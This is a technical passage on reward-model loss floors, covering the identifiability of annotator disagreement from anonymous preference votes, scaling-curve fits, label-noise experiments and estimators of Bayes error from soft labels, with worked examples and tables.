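The loss floor is the average entropy of the choice probabilities, so two populations with the same choice probabilities on every pair have the same floor. A larger model may get closer to that floor, and a larger dataset may allow a more accurate estimate of it, but neither will show which population produced the data.

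The same goes for anything else a developer might compute from the training run, such as the learned scores, the shape of the loss curve or the gain from doubling the model's size. These results all depend on the recorded choices, so if two populations produce the same distribution of choices, they also produce the same distribution of results.

The floor does give an upper limit on disagreement. For each pair, $\alpha+\tau$ is at most $1-\mu^2$, which equals $4p(1-p)$. This is never more than the pair's entropy divided by 0.693, so averaging over pairs gives:

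$$\text{average of } (\alpha+\tau) \;\le\; \frac{\text{loss floor}}{0.693}$$

With a floor of 0.388 nats, persistent disagreement and hidden ties together can therefore average at most 0.56. A dataset would reach this limit if 44% of pairs were unanimous and the others divided annotators into two equal, firm camps. But the average could also be zero, if all the entropy came from annotators who waver.

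A plateau also gives a valid upper limit on persistent disagreement, because a model's expected loss on new data can't be below the floor. If a model reached 0.1 nats on held-out pairs, persistent disagreement in that population would average no more than 0.14. A plateau near 0.6 nats would be compatible with almost any level of persistent disagreement.

### Differences in scores between people

Reward models work with scores, so it might seem that a model of each person's scores could recover more than the votes show. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, examine this possibility. They sort annotators into user types. Each type $u$ has its own scores, and its members choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one. If $\Delta_u$ is the difference between the scores that type $u$ gives the two responses, the choice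 probability is an average over types:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big]$$

The variance of $\Delta_u$ measures how much the types differ. Shirali and colleagues wanted to estimate it to improve DPO, which in effect treats the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ as $\sigma$ of the average $\Delta_u$. The resulting error depends mainly on the variance, so knowing the variance would make it possible to correct the error.

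They prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance without information about the annotators. An M-estimator assigns a penalty to each combination of a record and a possible estimate, then picks the estimate with the lowest total penalty. Least squares, maximum likelihood and ordinary reward-model training all work this way. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the amount of data grows.

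For the proof, let $\rho_1(V)$ be the penalty for the variance estimate $V$ when the first response wins, and $\rho_2(V)$ the penalty when the second wins. Neither can depend on the annotator's type, because the record doesn't include it. With unlimited data, the average penalty for the pair is:

$$p\,\rho_1(V) + (1-p)\,\rho_2(V)$$

The best $V$ therefore depends on the types only through the choice probabilities. If two populations have the same probabilities but different variances, the method gives the same estimate for both, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

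Shirali and colleagues use such populations in another of their proofs. Two equally common types choose a certain response over any alternative with probabilities of $2/3+s$ and $2/3-s$, and have no preference among the alternatives. The table shows what happens as the gap between the types grows:

| $s$ | Type A picks the response | Type B picks the response | Both together | Average score difference | Variance of score difference |
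|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 76.7% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 96.7% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 1.41 | 3.83 |

The types agree completely in the top row and usually make opposite choices in the bottom one, but the loss floor for these pairs is 0.637 in every row. The choice probabilities also match on every other pair of responses. Therefore, no estimator that uses only anonymous single choices can tell these populations apart, whether or not it is an M-estimator.

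The average score difference also changes from row to row, and Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices aren't enough to determine even which response has the higher average score. In one of their examples, every annotator gives the second response a score of 0.5. For the first response, 90% give a score of 1, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and give it −10. The first response has the lower average, −0.1 against 0.5, yet it wins 56% of the votes. It would win the same share if every annotator scored it about 0.24 points higher than the second.

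The general proof takes any population of annotators, multiplies their scores by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original annotators make up 1% of the total. The average scores stay the same, but 99% of the votes are now coin tosses. With larger multipliers, the votes become indistinguishable from coin tosses whatever the original ranking was, so no algorithm can reliably recover that ranking from them.

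These results apply when the votes are the only information we have about the scores. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which answers came from the same person is enough to estimate the variance approximately.

### When the coin is not fair

Assuming that annotators with no preference flip a fair coin makes the votes easier to interpret. These annotators may instead choose by habit, such as clicking the longer answer. If a researcher knew how strong the habit was, they could recover only a combination of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ from the votes. If its strength is unknown, as it usually would be, even the direction of people's real preferences can be uncertain.

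Suppose 70% of annotators have no preference between the Paris answers but always click the longer one, and the other 30% prefer the short one. The long answer gets 70% of the votes, although everyone with a preference prefers the short answer. If nobody has a preference and everybody clicks the longer answer, the votes are unanimous and the loss floor is zero. The loss therefore gives an upper limit on hidden ties only if annotators with no preference are equally likely to pick either answer.

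Showing the responses in random order solves part of this problem, because a habit of clicking the left-hand option then favors each response equally often, as a fair coin would. Random ordering does not correct for a habit that depends on a feature of the text, such as its length.

### Whether patterns across pairs can help

Saravanan and colleagues place no restriction on how a person's answers to different pairs relate to each other. Someone could firmly prefer terse answers about Paris and have no preference about Rome. The researchers can therefore choose a population for each pair separately, so votes on other pairs don't narrow the range of explanations. Real people are probably more predictable, so a model that assumes some regularity might learn more.

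*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the clearest result of this kind. If a population has exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, and both groups judge the same five or more items, then the choice probabilities for all the pairs generally determine both sets of scores.

Five responses is a natural threshold because it is the smallest number that gives at least as many equations as unknowns. Each pair of responses gives one equation. Only score differences matter, so with four responses each of the two groups has three unknown scores. The groups' relative size is a seventh unknown, but four responses form only six pairs. Five responses give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove that there normally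 is one.

This doesn't contradict the result on M-estimators. That proof shows that an estimate can depend only on the choice probabilities, so it can't recover the variance if populations with different variances can share the same probabilities on every pair. Restricting the population to two Bradley-Terry groups removes most such cases. Shirali and colleagues note that additional assumptions might make annotator types identifiable from anonymous data.

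*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes strict identifiability, where the solution is unique for every possible population apart from how the groups are named, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a zero share of all possible populations. Zhang and colleagues prove only generic identifiability and describe the exceptions as pathological. The populations in the table above are among these exceptions, because both types are indifferent between all the alternatives.

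Another exception matters more for studying disagreement. Suppose half the annotators score Paris answers higher the longer they are, and the other half have the opposite scores. Votes on every pair then split 50/50, whether the two camps care a little or a lot. Perfect symmetry is unlikely in practice, but near-symmetry is also a problem. If the camps make up 51% and 49% of annotators, the majority camp's choice gets between 50% and 51% of the votes on every pair, so all the information about the camps is in differences of less than one percentage point.

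Less polarized groups can also be hard to detect. To show that a mixture of Bradley-Terry groups need not follow a single Bradley-Terry model, Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups. One group scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. The third response beats the first 91.7% of the time, while a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other two pairs would predict 91.9%. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence would take about 80,000 votes on that pair, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. Some groups would be easier to detect, but a typical preference dataset has one vote per pair and often only two responses per prompt. Pooling enough votes would require assuming that tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

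Even successfully separating people into two groups would not show whether their choices were noisy. Sun and colleagues' derivation showed that the Bradley-Terry formula can describe a group of perfectly consistent people who differ from each other just as well as a group of people who each waver.

The ambiguity extends to any model in which people choose the response with the higher score and their scores fluctuate between judgments. We could record all of someone's scores at each judgment, then replace each record with a new person who has those scores permanently. The new people never change their choices, but one drawn at random makes each choice with the same probability as before. Patterns across pairs also match, because each new person has a score for every response. Anonymous votes can therefore support dividing people into groups if the assumptions about the groups are right, but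 apparent noise within a group could still come from lasting differences between its members.

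## Where the losses of trained preference models level off

A plateau is a useful upper limit on the loss floor only if the model's loss has come close to the floor. Published training runs show several ways a loss can level off well above the floor or at a value that has little to do with human disagreement.

### Forum votes and three kinds of test

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models improve with scale as predictably as language models do. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, collected about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. The answer with more net votes counts as preferred. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the ordinary reward-model loss, then measured the same loss on test sets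 from other sources.

| Test sets | Where the labels come from | Loss as the training data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | One response contains a planted error, or is off-topic or incomplete | Falls at every model size |
| Objective | Known answers in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following | Falls on all sets for the 72B model; mixed for 7B; no progress for 1.5B |
| Subjective | Preferences of people or of GPT-4 | Flat or rising at every model size |

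Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. The subjective category has three sources. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. HelpSteer2 has several trained annotators label each item according to guidelines, with checks for consensus. The third set comes from a benchmark called RMB and was labeled mainly by GPT-4. On all three, the 7B and 72B models had similar losses.

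One possible explanation for the flat curves is that models can keep learning facts but soon reach the limit of what is predictable about taste. If so, the curves would measure how much people disagree.

### Why the flat curves are not a floor

The rising curves can't be a floor, because the entropy of a fixed test set doesn't change during training, so any increase in loss is an increase in divergence. The objective tests show that a smaller model can also stall or get worse when there is plenty left to learn. The 7B model's loss rose on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the 72B model's fell. Those labels depend on which answer is correct, so a sufficiently knowledgeable predictor could get close to zero loss.

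A mismatch between the training and test data could also explain the flat curves. Wang and colleagues suspect that StackExchange voters and the test annotators want different things. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, and chose shorter answers when picking the best of 256 candidates. If Chatbot Arena visitors like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that gets better at predicting StackExchange votes will get worse at predicting the visitors' choices, even if the visitors all agree with each other.

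The GPT-4 labels make the disagreement reading even harder to defend, because a model's failure to predict GPT-4 doesn't measure variation between people. HelpSteer2's consensus checks should also remove some of the disagreement present in Chatbot Arena. The loss curves are similarly flat on these very different datasets, which suggests a cause other than annotator noise.

To see how much style mattered, the researchers adjusted the model's predictions for four features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. If $D$ is the difference between the two responses' scores and $Z$ is the list of their differences in style, the adjusted prediction is:

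$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\alpha D + \beta \cdot Z)$$

Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the loss on the test set, so the adjusted predictor uses information about those annotators' taste in style. This changed the loss substantially on Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4 set but hardly at all on HelpSteer2. With the adjustment, the 72B model had a lower loss than the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 set, where its loss was slightly higher. A conflict over style had hidden some of the benefit of size. More training data still did not lower the loss, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

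The factor $\alpha$ also affects the results, because the researchers fitted it even in the comparison without style control, where they set $\beta$ to zero. Both versions therefore have lower losses than the raw model. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability that annotators will prefer a response, and 70% of them do. Multiplying the model's score difference by 0.39 changes the prediction to 0.7 and cuts the loss from 0.765 to 0.611, without changing the ranking of the responses. A raw plateau may therefore be high only because the scores are too far apart for the new annotators.

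The forum data are better for finding a floor in the loss, because the training and test pairs come from the same source. The models saw each pair only once, so the loss recorded during training was in effect a loss on new pairs. It kept falling roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The 72B model's loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, so a run stopped at 12 million would have missed the drop. Wang and colleagues interpret it as the model learning a better way to represent preferences.

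Average accuracy on held-out forum pairs can make progress look slower than it is, because it combines two groups of pairs that the model learned at different speeds. When readers had preferred the longer answer, the model was right 82% of the time very early in training and stayed near that level, but when they had preferred the shorter one, its accuracy began at 57% and improved gradually.

Even a true floor on these pairs would apply to net votes, which combine the judgments of several readers. Combining judgments usually makes a label more predictable than one reader's choice. If 70% of readers prefer an answer and eleven readers vote independently, that answer wins 92% of the time. The entropy of the vote's result is 0.27 nats, compared with 0.61 for a single reader's choice.

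Further training on other data also improved predictions of Chatbot Arena choices. Without style control, the 72B WorldPM model predicted 65.5% of these choices correctly after fine-tuning on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, and 68.3% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 RLHFlow comparisons. Accuracy can rise without log loss falling, but the gain suggests that the model could still learn to predict visitors' choices better after its forum training.

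### The same answers under two choice formulas

The formula that turns scores into probabilities can also move the plateau. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Each move had a price that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Participants learned these values, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

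The researchers had set the value of every move, so they didn't need to learn any scores. They could test two formulas directly. Both use the logistic function, but they apply it to different quantities:

- *Partial return* is the total money gained or lost during the clip.
- *Regret* is the amount by which the van's moves fall short of the best possible driving.

Two clips might each cost $2, with the van driving toward its destination in one and away from it in the other. The partial-return formula predicts an even split because the totals are equal, while the regret formula favors the clip in which the van gets closer. If everyone prefers that clip, partial return still has a loss of 0.693 on the pair, and all of that loss comes from misfit.

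Knox and colleagues fitted a single number for each formula, a factor that scales all the rewards, and measured the loss on held-out answers. Guessing 50/50 gave a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. More answers would hardly have changed these figures, since there was only one number to fit. Someone who read each loss as an entropy, and assumed the same split on every pair, would infer a 69–31 split from partial return and a 74–26 split from regret, even though both losses came from the same people's answers.

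The true floor could be lower than 0.57, because regret may not be the right formula either. Participants could also answer "same", which the loss treats as half a vote for each clip. Each such answer has a loss of at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts, so the average loss reflects declared ties as well as changeable or conflicting preferences.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes several later projects that build on the regret formula. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues used it to train an agent directly on preferences, without a reward model. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related formula that does not assume ideal driving after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues showed in the same year that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either regret or partial return. This fine-tuning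 normally treats a whole response as a single decision, which removes most of the difference between the formulas. The 0.05-nat gap in the driving task is therefore not an estimate of the misfit in chat data.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose instead of changing the formula. In one experiment they showed participants each clip's partial return or regret, and in another they taught participants to calculate one of the two. Both interventions significantly lowered the loss under the matching formula, compared with a control group that judged clips from the same task with neither intervention. Changing only the wording of the question also helped in some settings.

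Participants who had been taught partial return still followed it in a different game, but those who had been taught regret did not. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Where the loss did fall, participants may have become more consistent, or their choices may have moved closer to what the formula assumes. The loss combines both effects, so the level where it plateaus on a dataset depends partly on how the collectors asked the question.

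### Fitting a floor to a scaling curve

Researchers often estimate a floor without reaching it, by training models of several sizes and extrapolating. The usual curve is:

$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-a}$$

$N$ is the model's size, $A$ and $a$ describe how fast the loss falls, and $E$ is the value the loss approaches as the model grows without limit. The same formula can use the amount of data or computing power instead of size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that $L-E$ should form a straight line on a log-log plot, but that the relationship is a local empirical model and different ranges can have different slopes.

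When fitting the curve, $E$ and $a$ can compensate for each other. Over a limited range, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly toward a low floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an example with six Pythia language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out $E$ changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. Drawing a straight line through $L-E$ doesn't avoid the problem, since it requires already knowing $E$ very accurately.

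An invented example shows how sensitive the estimated floor is to the loss of the largest model. Suppose reward models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters have held-out losses of 0.650 and 0.600. The table shows the fitted floor for several possible losses of a third model with 100 billion parameters. The last column converts that floor into a majority share, assuming that annotators split in the same proportion on every pair.

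| Loss of the 100B model | Fitted $E$ | Fitted $a$ | Equivalent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.580 | 0.567 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.30 | 76% |
| 0.570 | 0.525 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.10 | 86% |

A change of 0.02 nats in one measurement moves the fitted floor by 0.167 nats. If the third loss were 0.550, the loss would fall by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size, and the fit would have no finite floor. Testing every model on the same pairs cancels some of the sampling error in the differences between their losses, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. More model sizes would help, especially near the flat end of the curve, where models are the most expensive to train.

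Even a precise $E$ can include more than entropy. If the models vary in size but all train on the same amount of data, the constant includes the loss that comes from having too little data. A common remedy is to vary both:

$$L(N,D) = E + A\,N^{-a} + B\,D^{-b}$$

$D$ is the number of training examples. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, $E$ excludes the loss caused by too little data. It still includes misfit that persists at every size, such as the 0.057 nats that a Bradley-Terry model loses on the cycle of Paris answers.

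Recent scaling fits for reward models do not always estimate a floor. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) presents POLAR, a reward model pre-trained to distinguish responses written by different language models. Its validation loss closely follows a power law, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 for model size and 0.991 for computing power. The fitted curve has an exponent and a normalizing constant but no $E$ term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as scale increases. The good fit covers only the tested range, and the loss could still level off at larger scales. Even then, the floor would not measure human disagreement, because the pre-training labels depend on which model wrote a response, not on what a person preferred.

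### Experiments with known label noise

A cleaner way to test whether a plateau matches the floor is to add a known amount of noise. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, give the relevant formula. If a fraction $\eta$ of labels is flipped at random, a pair with choice probability $p$ has a new one:

$$p_\eta = p + (1-2p)\,\eta$$

A unanimous pair with 20% flips has a choice probability of 0.8 and therefore a predicted floor of 0.500 nats. The effect is smaller if annotators already disagreed:

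| Original split | Floor with no flips | Floor with 20% flips | Floor with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0.500 | 0.673 |
| Nine to one | 0.325 | 0.573 | 0.680 |
| Seven to three | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| Even | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

These figures assume that the test labels contain the same flips as the training labels. If the test labels are clean, a model that has correctly learned to predict 0.8 for unanimous pairs has a loss of only 0.223. Anyone comparing a measured plateau with the prediction has to know whether the test labels contain flips.

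Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three preference datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on them. They mainly measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to reference answers. For Llama-2 trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, this win rate fell from 56.8% with no added flips to 42.4% with 20% flipped and 35.2% with 40% flipped. With ROPO, their own method, it stayed between 78% and 79.2%.

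ROPO filters out the training pairs with the highest losses, replaces some of them with new ones, and adds a second term to the DPO loss. The new term is the probability that the model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. Its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the majority's choice with certainty, so its minimum is the Bayes error instead of the entropy. Liang and colleagues keep some of the original DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities may help avoid discrimination against minorities.

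They also examined losses on individual training pairs. Under DPO, flipped and unflipped pairs had similar losses, and the difference narrowed as training continued. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest losses, about 34% were flipped under DPO, compared with 60% under ROPO. Their theory suggests why DPO losses separate the two kinds of pairs poorly. If 60% of people prefer the recorded winner before any flips and the flip rate is 30%, the model's predictions must be within four percentage points of the optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than an unflipped one.

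ROPO also outperformed DPO when no flips were added, by 16 percentage points in win rate for Mistral on the Reddit summaries. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the original data contain a lot of noise. That is plausible, but ROPO's replacement pairs and different loss could also improve results on clean data, so the gain in win rate doesn't measure the noise.

Uniform flips are a crude imitation of human disagreement. Sun and colleagues instead model annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Their study, designed mainly to compare ways of training reward models, covers six levels of annotation noise in more than 12,000 training runs. They calculate that if response scores follow a normal distribution and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, making the scores about three times as spread out raises this to 84.3%. The corresponding floors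 work out at about 0.60 and 0.35 nats. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so two datasets can have very different floors just because one contains more closely matched responses.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this kind of noise at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators and scored the responses in 300,000 pairs. In one condition, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, the researchers drew each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels and used these models to select answers.

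The 33.6% is an estimate of the Bayes error, because a random draw differs from the noiseless label exactly when the less likely response wins. It implies a loss floor between 0.47 nats, if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, and 0.64 nats, if all pairs had the same split. The researchers could calculate the exact value, since they know the choice probability for every pair, but their scaling law describes how much the selected answers improve, as scored by the large model. This improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without noise, although the fit was slightly looser with noise.

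Neither win rates nor reward gains show whether a model's held-out loss levels off at the predicted value. One could check this directly by calculating the floor from the 70-billion-parameter model's probabilities, then measuring the smaller models' losses on new pairs with labels drawn in the same way. Any loss above the floor would come from limited size, data and training. With human labels, the original choice probabilities are unknown, so knowing how many flips were added would not be enough to calculate the floor exactly.

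The size of the increase after adding flips also would not show whether the loss comes from annotator disagreement or from the model's limitations. Suppose a model can't distinguish between pairs on which everyone prefers the longer answer and pairs on which everyone prefers the shorter one, and 70% are of the first kind. Its lowest possible loss is 0.611, which it gets by predicting 0.7 for every pair. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises that to 0.664. Both losses are the same as they would be if annotators had split seven to three on every pair.

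## Estimating the floor from several labels per item

Several labels on the same pair can show whether annotators disagree, which held-out loss can't distinguish from the model failing to tell pairs apart. If everyone agrees about a pair, its labels all match however poor the model is, whereas if annotators split seven to three, its labels often differ. Bayes-error estimators use these repeated labels directly, without training a model on the text. They start from soft labels, which estimate the choice probability, usually as the share of annotators who picked the first response.

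### Averaging over soft labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, propose a very simple estimator. The best possible classifier always predicts the majority's choice, so its error rate on a pair is the minority's share. If $c_i$ is the soft label of pair $i$, the estimated Bayes error over $n$ pairs is:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\min(c_1,\,1-c_1)+\cdots+\min(c_n,\,1-c_n)}{n}$$

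The counterpart for log loss replaces the minority's share with the entropy:

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-c_i\ln c_i-(1-c_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

Neither formula uses the pair's text or a reward model's scores, so a model that is too small or a poor fit of the Bradley-Terry formula can't inflate the result. Ishida and colleagues prove that $\hat\beta$ is unbiased if the soft labels are exact. With 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the estimate would then be within about 2.2 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

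Older estimators use each item's features and a single label. Some estimate how much the two classes overlap, and a more recent one fits a flexible model of the whole data distribution. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) review these methods in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* and note that some give only upper or lower bounds, while others need constants that are rarely known or too much memory for high-dimensional data. A shortcut is to train a classifier and put its predicted probabilities into the formula for $\hat\beta$. When Ishida and colleagues tried this on four synthetic datasets, the estimates tended to be too low on three, probably because the network was overconfident. Their own estimator did better, but they gave it the exact probabilities, which no survey of annotators can provide.

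### The bias from having few annotators

In practice, a soft label comes from a few votes. Suppose 70% of all annotators would choose the long Paris answer and a researcher asks four of them. The vote is unanimous 25% of the time, three to one 49% of the time, and tied 26% of the time. Treating the observed share as the true probability gives a plug-in estimate. The estimated error is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.25 for a three-to-one vote and 0.5 for a tie, so it averages 0.254, below the true value of 0.300. The average entropy estimate is 0.457 instead of 0.611.

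| Annotators per pair | Average error estimate | Average entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.254 | 0.457 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 0.300 | 0.601 |
| True value | 0.300 | 0.611 |

The observed share is correct on average, but both formulas are concave, so chance movements toward unanimity lower the estimate by more than movements toward an even split raise it. Adding more pairs doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same direction on every pair. The bias would make a reward model look worse than it is. A model that had reached the true floor of 0.611 would seem to have room to improve by 0.154 nats, and a researcher who mistook 0.457 for the true entropy would infer an 83–17 split.

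Ishida and colleagues show that knowing which response most people prefer can remove the bias from the error estimate. The researcher counts the share of votes for the other response, even when that share exceeds half. A sample with three votes for the short Paris answer then contributes 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the average is exactly 0.300. This works even with one label per pair, but the researcher must know the majority's choice on every pair, which is hardest to determine when the vote is close and the correction matters most.

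Ushio and colleagues work out how large the bias can be without such information. With $m$ annotators per pair, the plug-in estimate never overstates the Bayes error on average, and it understates it by at most:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}\right]$$

The first term applies to pairs with a clear majority and shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. The second applies to nearly even pairs and shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. For the Paris pair with four annotators, the limit is 0.131 and the actual bias is 0.046.

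The formula depends on the unknown choice probabilities, so Ushio and colleagues also derive a version that needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best existing model. They apply it to CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in which about 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories. With the categories merged into animals and other objects, the best model's error rate is 0.05%, so the bias is at most 0.276 percentage points. The bound from Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 55.7 points.

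This reassuring result doesn't carry over to preferences. If the best reward model is wrong on 30% of pairs, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the bias of about 16 percentage points with 50 annotators per pair and 63 points with four. The second limit is higher than the largest possible Bayes error. The true bias with four annotators can't exceed 19 points, the value for a dataset of evenly split pairs, but that could still change a conclusion about how much a reward model could improve.

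### When the soft labels come from different conditions

CIFAR-10H also shows a problem that more annotators would not solve. Ishida and colleagues merged its ten categories into two groups in four different ways, then compared the estimated Bayes error with the error of a Vision Transformer, a strong image classifier. The classifier's error was lower than the estimate in all four cases, which should be impossible if both refer to the same labels.

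They first suspected that the classifier had in effect learned the test set. However, its error was also below the estimate on a version of the test set without near-duplicates of training images, and on a newly collected test set. The likely explanation was that people had made the two sets of labels differently. The original dataset's creators searched for images by category name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove any that didn't belong. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among all ten categories. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more. When the researchers scored the classifier against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error rose to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

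The same thing could happen with preferences. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in conversations they had started themselves, so they knew what they had meant to ask. If a researcher later showed the same replies to five strangers, the strangers would have to guess, and might split more evenly. The estimated floor could then be higher than a reward model's actual loss on the original choices. Truncated responses, missing conversation history or less time to check facts could have the same effect. New annotators with detailed guidelines may instead agree more than the original ones did, which would make irreducible loss look like room for improvement. A floor can therefore be safely compared with a model's loss only if both use labels from the same kind of annotators, with the same instructions and information.

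Ishida and colleagues collected several labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They turned the annotators' votes into soft labels to estimate the Bayes error, and scored an ordinary network against labels drawn from the same annotators. The network's error was 3.85%, slightly above the estimated Bayes error of 3.48%.

### Correcting soft labels by calibration

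If the soft labels come from the wrong conditions but each item also has one label from the right conditions, it may be possible to correct the soft labels. Ushio and colleagues prove that calibrating them isn't enough. Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, the first response wins 70% of the time among all pairs with a soft label of 0.7. Suppose everyone prefers the first response on half the pairs and the second on the rest. Soft labels of 0.5 for every pair are perfectly calibrated, yet they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

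This also limits what a calibrated reward model can add. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions equals its expected log loss, so computing the entropy gives no information beyond the loss itself.

Ushio and colleagues recommend a particular method, isotonic calibration, which keeps the order of the soft labels but changes their values:

1. Sort the pairs from the lowest soft label to the highest.
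2. Fit a sequence of probabilities that never decreases along this order and is as close as possible, in squared error, to the single labels from the right conditions.
3. Use the fitted probabilities in the formula for the Bayes error.

For example, suppose three pairs have soft labels of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the original annotators chose the first, second and first response, respectively. The best non-decreasing fit to these choices is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With thousands of pairs, the method averages over much larger groups. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true Bayes error, with an upper bound on its error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of pairs.

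The guarantee requires that a pair with a higher true choice probability also have a higher soft label, though strangers may exaggerate or understate how lopsided the original choices were. This was plausible for the blurry images, where it mostly meant that harder images were harder for everyone. It is less plausible for preferences, because two groups of annotators can want different things. If strangers like long answers and the original annotators were indifferent to length, sorting by the strangers' votes would mix pairs that the original annotators judged very differently. The fitted probabilities would then be too close to one half, and the estimated floor would be too high. Random variation from having few votes also disturbs the order, and the guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to that variation.

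Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods on real data using a test called FeeBee. It replaces a share $\rho$ of the labels with coin tosses, which turns a Bayes error of $\beta$ into $\rho/2+(1-\rho)\beta$, and checks whether the estimates change accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the six datasets. However, the test can't show exactly how much noise the original labels contained.

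Both research groups also applied their estimators to paper acceptance at the machine-learning conference ICLR, a case closer to preferences. They used reviewers' average scores as uncalibrated soft labels and the final decisions as the labels to predict. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the data don't record whether a paper was good. A committee that reliably rejected good papers with a certain average score would have a Bayes error of zero. The estimates measure how hard it is to predict the committee's decisions from the scores, and they don't separate mistakes from legitimate reasons to overrule reviewers.

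### How the choice of estimator changes the verdict

Language datasets usually have far fewer labels per item than CIFAR-10H, so the correction for small samples can matter more than the votes themselves. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined this on GoEmotions, which has about 58,000 texts labeled for 27 emotions or as neutral, with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. Inoshita wanted to find out how much of a classifier's error would remain even with the best possible model.

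Part of the analysis uses Fano's inequality, which turns an entropy into a lower limit on the error rate. If an item has $K$ possible labels, entropy $H$ and error rate $e$, then:

$$H \le h(e) + e\,\ln(K-1)$$

Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $e$ and $1-e$. For a preference pair, $K$ is 2 and the last term disappears. The smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is then the minority's share, which is the quantity Ishida and colleagues average. With more than two labels, the Fano limit can be lower than the exact Bayes error, so Inoshita based the main results on the exact error.

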